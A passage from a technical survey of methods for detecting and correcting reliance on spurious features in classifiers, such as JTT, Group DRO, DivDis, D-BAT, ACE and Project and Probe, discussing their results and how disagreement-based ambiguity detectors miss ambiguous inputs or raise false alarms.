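The signal was weaker on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC than on the joined images, probably because the joined images have exactly two clear features, while photographs of people and birds have many more on which the heads can easily disagree. If the heads can satisfy a high bound by disagreeing about the lighting, the loss may not rise when the bound exceeds the mix rate of the intended concepts.

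The procedure takes many training runs, and Daniels and colleagues did not apply it to MultiNLI-CC, so there is no evidence yet that it works for text. They also already knew the true mix rates when they chose the cut-off, so a fair test would apply the same cut-off to new datasets whose mix rates the experimenters learn only afterwards.

### How recovery relates to flagging

Almost all these scores measure whether a method recovered two concepts that the experimenters had already named. The ACE comparison even uses test labels to decide which head counts as the bird classifier and which as the background classifier. This is reasonable for measuring recovery, and a few labels could be enough to assign the heads when they are good. But the scores do not show how well a system would flag ambiguity without labels.

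A recovery score is also a poor measure of the quality of the flags. Suppose two classifiers each reach 90% on the HappyFaces validation set, where half the images are in conflict, and we use their disagreements to flag 1,000 new images, 100 of which are in conflict. If each classifier's mistakes are independent and equally common on all images, they disagree on 82 of the conflicting images and 162 of the others, so only about a third of the flags are correct. If the mistakes are still independent but occur only on conflicting images, the classifiers flag 68 of these and none of the others. The recovery score is 90% in both cases. Reporting the share of conflicts caught and the share of flags that are correct would distinguish the two cases, and the experimenters already have the labels to calculate these shares.

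The testbeds also favour disagreement methods by giving the heads few ways to disagree. The target data mostly recombine familiar parts, such as a known word with a known expression. New cameras, fonts or kinds of bird, which could also make the heads disagree, appear only by accident. HappyFaces could include a control group of novel but unambiguous images, such as smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" in a typeface absent from the labelled data.

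## What changes when a few examples break the correlation

A single correctly labelled cow on sand in the source data is enough to rule out the ground rule. Most methods for finding shortcuts rely on such exceptions, and a standard dataset may contain very few of them. These are the groups in the original Waterbirds training set:

| Group | Photographs | Bird matches background? |
|---|---|---|
| Land bird on land | 3,498 | Yes |
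| Water bird on water | 1,057 | Yes |
| Land bird on water | 184 | No |
| Water bird on land | 56 | No |

(An appendix by Lee and colleagues gives the same four numbers with the two kinds of bird swapped.)

The 240 exceptions make up 5% of the training set. The background rule gets them all wrong, but they need not make a large network rely on the bird, because it can use the background for the other photographs and memorise the exceptions. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a network until it classified every training photograph correctly. On new photographs, its average accuracy was 97.3% but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. When the researchers stopped training early, the network was right on only 7.1% of its worst training group, whereas by the end of training the exceptions had almost no loss. The exceptions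 are therefore much easier to find by their loss early in training than at the end.

### Errors early in training

*Just Train Twice* (JTT) uses these early errors. It works as follows:

1. Train a model in the standard way, but stop early.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Train a second model on the same data, with each example in the error set repeated many times.

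Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) found in *Just Train Twice* that this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.6% to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3%. The error set contained 49 of the 56 water birds on land (87.5%), but these made up only 19.1% of the set, so it held about 257 photographs. The rates they report for each group imply that about 70 of the rest were land birds on water and about 136 were water birds on water.

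More than half of the error set therefore consisted of photographs that follow the correlation. The water birds on water were probably included because water birds are rare in the training set and so harder to learn. Even so, removing them from the error set lowered the second model's worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. JTT is thus better at improving a classifier than at detecting exceptions.

The method also requires someone to know about the background already. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping time and the number of repetitions using validation photographs with group labels. When they chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was only 62.5%. They needed few group labels, since 119 validation photographs worked about as well as the full set.

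If no training photographs break the correlation between bird and background, an early model that relies on the background may still make some errors, perhaps on a beach that shows both land and water. Repeating these photographs may improve the second model's recognition of backgrounds, but it doesn't train the model to use the bird. If the first model makes no errors, JTT has no photographs to repeat and is the same as standard training.

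### A deliberately biased partner

*Learning from Failure* trains two networks at the same time. The first learns mainly from examples it already fits well, which exaggerates its reliance on the shortcut. The second gives more weight to examples that the first fits poorly.

If p is the probability that the first network assigns to the correct label, its loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is p^q times the gradient of the usual cross-entropy. With q = 0.7, an example at p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual influence, while one at p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. For the second network, the weight of each example is

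W = L_B / (L_B + L_D),

where L_B and L_D are the cross-entropy losses of the biased network and the second network. Suppose the source data include a cow on sand, and the biased network gives "cow" a probability of 5% while the second gives it 40%. The weight is then 0.77. For a cow on grass, with probabilities of 99% and 90%, it is 0.09.

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested the method on coloured digits. The colour matched the digit in all but a small share of the source images. The table shows percentage accuracy on test images in which every combination of digit and colour was equally common. A classifier that relied only on colour would score 10%.

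| Exceptions in source data | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.6 | 85.4 | 84.5 |
| 2% | 62.3 | 80.5 | 76.3 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 74.0 | 71.3 |
| 0.5% | 35.3 | 63.4 | 59.7 |

When exceptions fell from 5% to 0.5% of the training images, Learning from Failure lost 22 percentage points of accuracy, about half as much as standard training. The lowest share tested was 0.5%. If there were no exceptions, both networks could fit every image by its colour, and the weights would favour images whose colour is hard to recognise.

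The signal also depends on which concept is easier to learn. When Nam and colleagues made colour the intended label and the digit the unintended feature, standard training reached 99.97%, and the losses on matching and conflicting images were almost indistinguishable. The method therefore finds exceptions only if the model relies on a shortcut that fails on them. It would give no warning about a model that had learned the intended concept, even though the correlation was just as strong.

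### Group labels and balanced data

Group DRO needs a label for the background as well as the bird on every training photograph. It then minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

loss = max over groups g of (average loss in group g).

When the water birds on land are the worst group, each of the 56 photographs counts for 1/56 of the loss, however many land birds on land there are. But a network that memorises the training set has zero loss in every group, so the worst-group loss is also zero. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% when trained to convergence with standard settings and 86.0% with early stopping. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, also notes that Group DRO can overfit small groups without strong regularisation.

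If no examples break the correlation, two of the four groups are empty and the background rule has zero loss in the other two. The background labels would not help, because they would duplicate the bird labels.

Last-layer retraining keeps a trained network's features and refits only its final layer on data in which every group is equally common. In Waterbirds, the smallest of the four groups has 56 training photographs, so a balanced subset of the training data contains at most 224. Nguyen's version trains the features on one part of the data and the final layer on another. This probably helps because the network hasn't memorised the exceptions in the second part, so it still makes errors on them that the final layer can learn from.

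If no source photograph breaks the correlation, the source set cannot supply a balanced sample. Labelled target photographs could fill the empty groups. Lee and colleagues used them this way when they compared DivDis with Deep Feature Reweighting, a form of last-layer retraining. Even with these labels, the retrained layer can use the bird only if the frozen features represent it.

### From no exceptions to many

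Lee and colleagues also tested both complete and incomplete correlation. They used Shah and colleagues' images, which each join a picture of a digit to a picture of a vehicle, and gradually added source images that broke the correlation between digit and vehicle. The vehicle was the intended concept.

The mix ratio describes the labelled source data. It is 0 when the correlation in that data is complete and 1 when the source has the same distribution as the target. It is easy to confuse with the mix rate, which describes the target data. The digit and the vehicle varied independently in the target data, so the mix rate was about 50% throughout, even when the mix ratio was 0.

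At a mix ratio of 0, standard training, JTT and Group DRO all did no better than guessing on the target, while DivDis scored above 75%. As the mix ratio rose, source and target became more alike and the methods' accuracies converged. This fits the explanation that JTT and Group DRO fail because they have no exceptions to learn from, and that DivDis can partly replace those exceptions with unlabelled target images. But 75% is well below the 95.4% that Shah and colleagues reached by training a network on the vehicles alone.

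Lee and colleagues also compared the methods' worst-group accuracy on ordinary Waterbirds and on CelebA photographs labelled by hair colour. The table shows the results in per cent when they chose each method's settings by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, and by average accuracy, which does not.

| Dataset and basis for choosing settings | DivDis | JTT | Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
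| Waterbirds, by worst group | 85.6 | 86.7 | 78.0 |
| Waterbirds, by average | 81.0 | 62.5 | 44.1 |
| CelebA, by worst group | 55.0 | 81.1 | 77.2 |
| CelebA, by average | 55.0 | 40.6 | 24.4 |

DivDis does best without group labels. When group labels are available, JTT does slightly better than DivDis on Waterbirds and much better on CelebA, so disagreement training is not always the better choice when the source data contain exceptions.

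### ACE on ordinary Waterbirds

Exceptions are a problem for disagreement methods too. Both heads train on the bird labels, so a head that relies on the background gets 5% of the source photographs wrong, and the source loss pushes it away from the background rule. Daniels and colleagues tested how much this matters by running ACE, DivDis and D-BAT on the unmodified Waterbirds data. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the spread across runs after the ± sign.

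| Method | Bird | Background | Worst group, for the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |

ACE with a bound of 0.5 had the highest worst-group accuracy, but its lead over DivDis was smaller than the spread in DivDis's results. With a bound of 0.1, ACE was barely distinguishable from standard training. ACE's lead was clearer on the background, where it beat DivDis by almost 18 points with a bound of 0.5. This matters for detecting ambiguity because a flag is more reliable when both heads have learned a recognisable concept.

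DivDis's 67.7% is also below the 81.0% and 85.6% that Lee and colleagues reported for the same dataset. Daniels and colleagues chose the DivDis settings without target labels, which may explain part of the gap. A difference of more than 13 points between two tests of the same method is a reason not to rank the methods on this table alone.

In a second set of runs, Daniels and colleagues trained one head on bird labels and the other on background labels, so the exceptions no longer penalized the background head. D-BAT's accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%, and its worst-group accuracy from 33.1% to 50.3%. ACE's worst-group accuracy with a bound of 0.5 rose to 75.6%, but with a spread of 7.0 points.

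### Two methods from August 2026

JTT has to find exceptions before the network memorises them, whereas Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for them afterwards. Kumar reasons that a memorised answer depends on details of one photograph, so it should change more easily than an answer from a rule that covers thousands. Kumar trained a network on Waterbirds to convergence, blurred every training photograph by the same amount, and flagged those whose predicted label changed.

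The blur changed the prediction for about 70% of the photographs in each of the two exception groups, compared with 7.3% for land birds on land and 3.5% for water birds on water. Because the matching groups are much larger, 293 of the 462 flagged photographs were still false positives. Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged photographs and retrained the network with these four groups equally represented. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels.

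The result is promising for a method that uses no group labels, even to choose its settings, but it comes from one dataset and one random seed. Kumar did not test other amounts of blur or compare the method with JTT under matched conditions. JTT's 86.7% is not directly comparable because standard training already reached 72.6% in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

The method could not work under complete correlation, because there would be no exceptions to memorise. It would still flag some photographs, since 6.4% of the matching photographs changed label when blurred, but these would be photographs that are hard to classify once blurred, not ones on which two concepts disagree.

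*UNMASK* looks for shortcuts in text. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains *never*", and writes each as a small test that a program can run. The program keeps each pattern that is associated with a label in two separate parts of the training data. It then checks whether the classifier predicts that label unusually often on examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. For patterns that pass this check, a language model edits the text to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning, and the program measures how much the classifier's prediction changes.

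On sentence pairs labelled for entailment or contradiction, this procedure confirmed that the classifier BERT relied on nine of ten candidate patterns and the classifier RoBERTa relied on six. *UNMASK* also used the patterns as group labels for last-layer retraining on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that earlier work achieved with hand-labelled groups. JTT would not have worked there because BERT misclassified too few of the training comments, only about 3%.

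Parts of *UNMASK* would fail under complete correlation. If *never* appeared in every contradiction and nowhere else, there would be no examples of it with a different label to check, and balanced groups would be impossible to build. An optional filter that treats patterns found in nearly every member of a class as part of the label's definition would also discard *never*.

We could still use edits to test what the classifier relies on, such as by rewriting a contradiction without *never* and checking whether its answer changes. In the cow and camel example, we would replace the grass with sand and leave the cow alone. A changed prediction would show that the classifier relies on the ground. But the editor has to decide which edits preserve the meaning, and so supplies the information about the intended concept that the source data lack.

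### When exceptions look like labelling errors

A classifier that recognises only the ground can't distinguish a correctly labelled cow on sand from a mislabelled camel on sand. The order in which a network learns examples during training doesn't clearly separate the two cases either. Nam and colleagues compare the exceptions that their networks learned late with earlier findings that networks fit common patterns first and randomly mislabelled examples later.

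Confusing wrong labels with real exceptions can cause harm in two ways. If 1% of the Waterbirds labels were wrong, about 48 photographs would be mislabelled, nearly as many as the 56 that show water birds on land. JTT would probably put many of the mislabelled ones in its error set and then train the second model on their wrong labels repeatedly. A cleaning program that deletes examples with high loss could instead remove the real exceptions and make the correlation complete.

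In principle, a little label noise should not matter much. Suppose 1% of labels are wrong at random. A cow on sand is then 99 times as likely to be labelled "cow" under the animal rule as under the ground rule, so three such photographs favour the animal rule by a factor of almost a million. Standard training doesn't compare the two rules this way. A model that has already learned to rely on the ground can fit the three photographs individually without adopting the animal rule.

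To distinguish exceptions from random errors, we can split the suspicious examples in half, hold out one half, and train a new model with extra weight on the other. If the examples are real exceptions, the model may learn to recognise the animal from the half it trains on and do better on the held-out half. Random errors have no common pattern to learn, so they should not produce this improvement. Systematic errors could, for example if one labeller consistently misread the instructions, so a person should still look at some of the pictures.

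### MaskTune

MaskTune, a 2022 method by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, works without examples that break the correlation. It trains an image classifier in the standard way, finds the parts of each training image that most affect the prediction, and covers them. It then briefly trains the classifier on the covered images with their original labels. If the classifier relied on the grass to predict "cow", it now has to use something else, such as the animal, which is still visible.

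This creates a second candidate classifier without unlabelled target data, which DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all require. We can also keep both versions of the classifier and withhold an answer when they disagree. For example, they should disagree on an image of a cow on sand if one uses the ground and the other uses the animal.

MaskTune works best when the concepts occupy different parts of the image. Covering an object hides both its colour and its shape, so the classifier can't learn from either. MaskTune also doesn't identify which concept the labeller intended. If the first classifier had relied on the animal, covering the animal would tend to make the second rely on the grass.

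## How disagreement-based detectors fail

A disagreement-based detector misses an ambiguous input when its predictors agree on it. For example, both may classify a cow on sand by the ground. The detector raises a false alarm when the predictors disagree on an input that has the same label under all the candidate concepts, such as a cow on grass photographed with an unfamiliar camera.

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023; ICLR 2024), Benoit, Jiang and colleagues studied when DivDis and D-BAT fail to find the intended concept. They scored each method mainly by the accuracy of its best predictor, which they picked using the true labels. A low score shows that no predictor learned the intended concept, but not how many inputs a detector would flag wrongly.

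### How the unlabelled data steer the second classifier

Benoit and colleagues describe unlabelled data by its *spurious ratio*, the share of inputs on which the intended and unintended concepts give the same label. With two concepts, this ratio is one minus the mix rate.

One analysis of the quadrant example takes the x1 rule as the intended concept and assumes that the first classifier has learned the x2 rule. It then varies the mix rate and works out which line each method adds. Ordinary DivDis trains its heads together, which is harder to analyse, so the analysis uses DivDis-Seq, a version that trains them one after the other.

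| Mix rate | Second line from DivDis-Seq | Second line from D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | The x1 rule | The x2 rule with its labels reversed |
| 75% | A line 34° from the x1 rule | Reversed x2 rule in theory, a line on the way to it in practice |
| 100% | The diagonal, 45° from the x1 rule | The x1 rule |

DivDis-Seq looks for a line that disagrees with the first classifier on half of the target points. At a mix rate of 50%, that line is the x1 rule. At 100%, it is the diagonal, which agrees with the x2 rule on half of the disputed points, so a detector would miss that half. At 75%, a detector would miss a third of the disputed points. D-BAT can raise false alarms instead. At a mix rate of 50%, its second line disagrees with the first everywhere, and half of the resulting flags are wrong.

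The proof for D-BAT has a gap. It assumes completely confident classifiers, for which any agreement on the target has an infinite penalty. But the reversed x2 rule misclassifies every source point, so its cross-entropy on the source is infinite too. The outcome therefore depends on α, the weight of the agreement penalty. At a mix rate of 50%, half of the target points lie in the source quadrants. A flexible second model minimises its loss there by giving the source label a probability of 1/(1 + α/2), which falls below 50% only when α exceeds 2. With a smaller α, the second model still favours the source labels there, and D-BAT can still find the x1 rule. Benoit and colleagues did observe the reversal in experiments with a large α.

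The pattern also appeared on images that join a digit to a car or a truck. D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 100% and DivDis at 50%, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other mix rates. These tests used large weights (5 for D-BAT and 50 for DivDis), but the pattern remained with the best weight for each mix rate.

The effect was much smaller on CelebA-CC, where hair colour was the intended concept and gender the unintended one. D-BAT's accuracy was 84.6% at a mix rate of 100% and 82.8% at 50%, while DivDis-Seq scored 84.8% and 86.1%. One possible reason is the imbalance between the two kinds of conflict in CelebA-CC, which makes the DivDis loss suit a target made up almost entirely of conflicts. The 30-point drop is therefore better treated as a possible loss than a typical one.

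### Missed ambiguity

The simplest cause of a miss is that the unlabelled data contains no disputed inputs. In Benoit and colleagues' tests on joined images, both methods approached chance as the mix rate approached zero. Disputed inputs can also be too rare to influence training. At a mix rate of 0.1%, 94% of random batches of 64 contain no disputed inputs.

Disputes may also appear after the check. A farm might test its classifier on spring photographs, find no conflict between the animal and the ground as cues, and then have a drought that turns the meadows to dust. A monitor has to keep examining new inputs to catch this. D3M, the method in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, collects unlabelled samples from deployment inputs. In its theory, growing disagreement is equivalent to growing error if the correct labelling rule has not changed and the gap in disagreement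 is large enough. It could therefore respond to the drought, but not to a farmer who starts using "cow" to mean only dairy cows.

#### When no predictor has learned the concept

Predictors may disagree on many inputs and still all fail to learn the intended concept. Benoit and colleagues prove that this is possible when networks are flexible enough to produce any labels on the target data. Suppose the predictors disagree on four photographs, all of cows. Four photographs form six pairs, so six classifiers can each label a different pair as cows and the other two photographs as camels, and a seventh can label all four as camels. Any two of these seven classifiers agree on at most half of the photographs, yet none is right on more than half. The general construction gives 2,047 such classifiers for 1,024 photographs.

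Trained networks do not produce arbitrary labels like these, and Benoit and colleagues measured how regular the learned rules were. They labelled images with a predictor's answers, trained two new networks on those labels from different random starts, and recorded how often the two agreed on further images. On Waterbirds, this *agreement score* was 0.84 for the true labels and 0.55 when the labels on the target were random. Without pretraining, the predictors from DivDis scored 0.91 and those from D-BAT scored 0.89, so both methods had found patterns that networks learn easily. But worst-group accuracy was 29% for DivDis and 25% for D-BAT, so the patterns were not the type of bird. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet raised worst-group accuracy to 81% for DivDis and 59% for D-BAT.

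Networks learned the unintended patterns at least as consistently as the intended one, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to recognise a meaningful concept by that consistency.

The choice of network and pretraining also had a large effect on worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC. The table shows this accuracy, in per cent, for some of the ten combinations that Benoit and colleagues tried. "ViT" is a vision transformer. MoCo-v2 and the masked autoencoder are ways of pretraining on unlabelled images.

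| Network and pretraining | Standard training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labelled ImageNet | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| ViT, labelled ImageNet | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 |
| ViT, masked autoencoder | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 |
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 |

D-BAT scored about 10 points lower with the second-best combination than with the best, and DivDis about 21 points lower. ImageNet accuracy was no guide to which network to use, because the ViT with the masked autoencoder had the highest ImageNet accuracy but was not the best choice here. Standard training on the bird data did not reveal the problem either. The two networks with labelled pretraining scored within three points of each other under standard training, but 48 points apart with DivDis.

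Benoit and colleagues also report gaps of 15 to 17 points on Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in 65 classes, but these gaps are weaker evidence about ambiguity. The ViT with labelled pretraining reached 75.9% there with standard training alone, almost 15 points more than the second-best network, so much of its lead did not come from disagreement. It was the best network for both methods on Office-Home, although DivDis reached only 22.7% with it on the birds.

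Concentrating on difficult examples may also fail to find the missing concept. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that this leads either to the same solutions as an ordinary ensemble or to spurious correlations. It calls ordinary ensembles a surprisingly strong baseline, although its own method beat them with larger image networks.

A single model's uncertainty is also a poor backup when the heads agree. *Active Learning of Robust Models* illustrates that this uncertainty is badly calibrated where training data are sparse, which is where the intended and unintended features conflict.

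#### A third concept behind the first two

Two heads can learn two real concepts and still miss a third concept that also fits the source labels. Suppose every cow in the source photographs has horns, so that "cow" could also mean "horned animal". Both the animal rule and the ground rule label a hornless cow on grass as a cow, but the horn rule does not. If the three rules vary independently in the target and each gives both labels equally often, at least two of them disagree on 75% of the inputs. Heads that follow the animal and ground rules disagree on only 50%, so they miss one-third of the ambiguous inputs.

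Benoit and colleagues built a case with three concepts to show that unlabelled data can help one network and cause another to fail. The intended concept divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They added two concepts that divided the images in other ways, one especially easy for an MLP (a simple fully connected network) to learn and the other especially easy for a ResNet-18. The source data consisted of roughly 12,000 images to which all three concepts gave the same label.

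They then chose about 24,000 unlabelled images on which the intended concept always contradicted the MLP's easy rule but matched the ResNet's easy rule half the time. D-BAT reached 89.2% accuracy with the MLP and 56.7% with the ResNet, where chance is 50%. When they swapped the roles of the two easy rules, accuracy fell to 55.4% with the MLP and rose to 77.0% with the ResNet.

D-BAT's first model learns whichever rule is easy for its architecture, and the second learns to contradict it. Contradicting the easy rule gives the intended concept if that rule is wrong on every unlabelled image, but if the rule is right half the time, so is its opposite. A detector would still be correct to flag the images in the second case, because some pair of concepts conflicts on every one of them. But a person who labelled the flagged images would find each model right about half the time and have no good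 model to keep.

Benoit and colleagues selected the images knowing all three rules, so the experiment does not show how often this happens by chance. The contrast was also weaker when they replaced the MLP with a vision transformer, which still scored 68.1% with images chosen to favour the ResNet. They did not run the experiment with DivDis.

Training more predictors did little to improve accuracy when Benoit and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds-CC. They took the second-best network for each method and increased the number of predictors from two to five. The accuracy of D-BAT's best predictor stayed at 57.1%, and that of DivDis's varied between 48.4% and 51.7%. With many more heads, such as 64, DivDis got worse. Benoit and colleagues suspect that this is because its loss averages over all pairs of heads, and that using the most similar pair might work better.

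They conclude that using more than two hypotheses brings no meaningful improvement. That conclusion seems too general, because Waterbirds-CC has only two planted concepts. On Lee and colleagues' collages, which had four, two extra heads raised accuracy on the house number by almost nine points. The evidence still shows that extra predictors cannot make up for a poor choice of network.

### False alarms

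A second model that reverses the first produces the most false alarms. If the first model classifies by the ground and the second gives the opposite answer on all 1,000 target photographs, then at a mix rate of 10%, 900 of the 1,000 flags are wrong. Testing the second model on held-out source photographs exposes the reversal only if the model also reverses its answers there. The test therefore misses a model that has learned to recognise target photographs, for example by a new camera's tint, and reverses its answers only on them.

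Heads can also disagree because of a feature that has nothing to do with the labels. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains heads to do this to detect unfamiliar images in remote sensing. During training, it blurs each image with 30% probability. All the heads learn the correct labels for the clean images, and a separate loss term rewards different predictions on the blurred ones. Heads trained this way on cows and camels would disagree about a blurred cow on grass, although the animal rule and the ground rule both label it a cow. This is useful for detecting novelty, but it shows that heads can fit the source labels and disagree strongly without representing rival concepts.

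A harmless shift can cause the same problem for tests of whole batches. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes how the Detectron could raise a false alarm when the original model still classifies the new inputs correctly. If those inputs lie away from the source data, a flexible rival model can shift its decision boundary to label them differently without losing accuracy on the source. Comparing the result with source batches does not prevent the false alarm, because those batches do not contain the shift that makes this disagreement possible. The paper illustrates the failure with a diagram but does not measure how often it occurs. In its experiments, the Detectron detected harmful shifts well.

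False alarms also become more common when the target inputs are harder than the source inputs. At a mix rate of 10%, two heads that independently misapply their concepts to 5% of inputs produce about 176 flags per 1,000 inputs, and about half are correct. If the error rate rises to 20% on a set of dark, distant photographs, flags rise to 356, but only 68 of them are for disputed photographs. Heads that share most of their network may make the same mistakes, which would reduce false alarms but leave the errors undetected.

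Daniels and colleagues acknowledge this problem in an experiment on detecting tampered measurements, where the whole target set was harder than the source. They suggest the change in difficulty could make heads disagree consistently even where the true concepts agree.

### What the proposed remedies fix

ACE addresses the failures caused by a poorly matched disagreement loss. Its loss encourages disagreement only on selected inputs, so it does not push the second head to reverse the first or require the concepts to be independent. But the user must choose a suitable lower bound on the mix rate. If the bound is 50% and the true mix rate is 10%, the heads must disagree on at least 500 of 1,000 photographs to satisfy the loss, although the concepts disagree on only 100. At most a fifth of the flags can then be correct.

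Choosing the bound by validation loss is meant to prevent this, but the chosen bound may still produce false alarms if the heads can keep the loss low by disagreeing about blur or lighting.

Daniels and colleagues name two fundamental limitations of ACE: it is sensitive to the bound, and its heads may disagree on unrelated features while still fitting the source labels. For the first, they suggest that novelty detection might help estimate the mix rate, provided it does not count unfamiliar inputs on which the concepts still agree. That condition is hard to meet, because the novelty detector would have to separate those inputs from ones on which the concepts disagree, the same distinction for which ACE needs the estimate.

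One proposed fix for unrelated features is to penalise the network when its features differ between source and target, as in domain adaptation. This could stop the heads from using a new camera's tint, but it could also remove real ambiguity. Suppose the features record both the animal and the ground, and cows on sand appear only in the target. The source and target features can then match completely only if the network stops recording either the animal or the ground, and then no head can detect the conflict. A milder penalty might remove the tint and keep the animal, but nobody can tell from the penalty alone which of the two it has removed.

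ACE's experiments leave the other kinds of miss largely untested. They all used two heads, although the loss can handle more. With F concepts and two labels, there are 2^F − 2 ways for the concepts to disagree, which is 2 for two concepts and 14 for four. If the bound is 0.1 and ACE divides it evenly, a batch of 64 supplies fewer than 0.5 inputs for each of the 14 groups. The algorithm rounds this down to zero and has nothing to train on. Pooling the groups avoids the rounding but doesn't guarantee that every kind of conflict is selected. The image tests also used only one network architecture, ResNet-50, so it is unclear whether ACE is less sensitive to architecture than DivDis and D-BAT. Benoit and colleagues' study predates ACE and does not settle this.

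*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) addresses excessive disagreement in Rosenfeld and Garg's error bound. Where source and target inputs overlap, the bound's critic has to agree with the model on a source photograph and disagree with it on a nearly identical target photograph. The critic therefore tends to disagree too much, which makes the error estimate too high. Mishra and Liu train another classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and multiply the critic's loss for each target input by the probability that this classifier assigns to "target". If a target photograph of a cow on grass is equally likely to come from either set, its loss is halved.

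With critics based on logits and models trained without domain-adversarial methods, this reduced the average gap between the estimated and true error from 15.3 to 11.9 percentage points. However, the bound held in only 93.4% of cases, down from 98.9%. Mishra and Liu suspect that the method sometimes overestimates the overlap. Concept ambiguity could cause this mistake. If the network represents only the ground, a cow on sand produces the same logits as the camels on sand that are common in the source. The method would then discourage the critic from disagreeing on one of the few inputs where disagreement matters.

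Benoit and colleagues recommend combining different disagreement losses according to an estimate of the mix rate, or collecting unlabelled data with a mix that suits the method. Both require knowing roughly how often the concepts conflict. They also suggest giving each predictor a different architecture and pretraining, which helps when one kind of network is unlikely to learn a concept. In their three-concept experiment, an MLP and a ResNet-18 that each learned its easy rule would have disagreed on about half of the unlabelled images even without a disagreement loss. But the three types of network that Scimeca and colleagues tested all relied mainly on colour, so an ensemble with one of each would probably have missed the same ambiguity.

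## Using pretrained representations to propose candidate concepts

A network pretrained on a large, varied collection of images computes features for many things besides the label we want to predict. Its features for the cow and camel photographs probably record both the animal and the ground, since both help to tell pictures apart. We can therefore freeze the network, turn each photograph into a list of, say, 1,024 numbers, and look for candidate concepts among simple rules that use those numbers to fit the source labels. Such a rule, called a *readout* or *probe*, is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and checks the sign.

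A class of very flexible networks makes every new photograph look ambiguous, and restricting the candidates to linear readouts helps. Linear readouts of 1,024 features, with no constant term, have a VC dimension of 1,024. With a million source and a million target examples, Rejectron's ε* is about 34% for this class. It is about 4% for readouts of only 16 combinations of features, if we choose the combinations using separate data. But with little source data, even the linear class is too flexible. If there are fewer source photographs than features, we can usually find a linear readout that fits every source label and gives a new photograph whichever label we like.

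### Directions that predict the label

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Project and Probe*, reduce the features to a few directions in two steps:

1. Find the direction in feature space that best predicts the source labels. Then find the best direction at right angles to the first, then the best at right angles to both, and so on up to d directions.
2. Describe each labelled target example by its position along these d directions, and fit a linear classifier to those d numbers.

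The directions need not match concepts. Suppose the only features are the ground and the animal, with +1 for grass and cows and −1 for sand and camels. The source photographs show cows on grass, at (1, 1), and camels on sand, at (−1, −1), so the best direction is the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2. The only direction at right angles to it is (1, −1)/√2, which gives 0 for every source photograph and so can't separate the cows from the camels there. But it gives −√2 for a cow on sand and √2 for a camel on grass. Adding the two directions gives the ground rule, and subtracting the second from the first gives the animal rule. A few labelled cows on sand would show which combination is right.

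This suggests flagging photographs as ambiguous when they have large values along directions that hardly vary in the source data. In this example, the size of the second value is exactly the local-ensemble score, so it would also be large for harmless novelty such as an unfamiliar tint.

Keeping more directions has a cost. With M labelled target examples, Chen and colleagues bound the extra error, up to constant factors, by

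‖(I − Π_d)·w*‖ + (√d + B·√ln(1/δ)) / √M,

where w* is the best linear classifier for the target using all the features, Π_d projects onto the d directions, B is the largest possible loss and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The first term is the length of the part of w* that the chosen directions leave out. In the example, if w* is the animal rule and has length 1, keeping only the diagonal leaves out a part of length 0.71, and keeping both directions leaves out nothing. The second term grows with d. With 64 labels, going from 1,024 directions to 16 reduces √d/√M from 4 to 0.5. Choosing the 16 directions at random would save just as much on the second term, but would typically leave out a part of w* with 99% of its length.

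Chen and colleagues tested the method on six datasets. It was the best or tied for best on each, and they report gains of 5–15% over earlier methods such as last-layer retraining, which fits a linear classifier to all the features. The gains were smaller on the two larger datasets. With one labelled target image per class, accuracy rose from 87.1% to 91.2% on Living17, a set of animal photographs, and from 17.5% to 20.2% on FMoW, a set of satellite images. One direction was enough for mild shifts, but severe shifts needed more.

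The method also needs more target labels than these comparisons suggest, because Chen and colleagues used a separate labelled target set to choose the number of directions and the training settings. They mention choosing features without any target labels as future work.

### Classifiers that respond to different features

A different approach trains many complete classifiers on the same features and penalises them for being alike. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, compare two classifiers by their gradients, which show how each classifier's output would change if the features changed slightly. For every source example, the training loss includes

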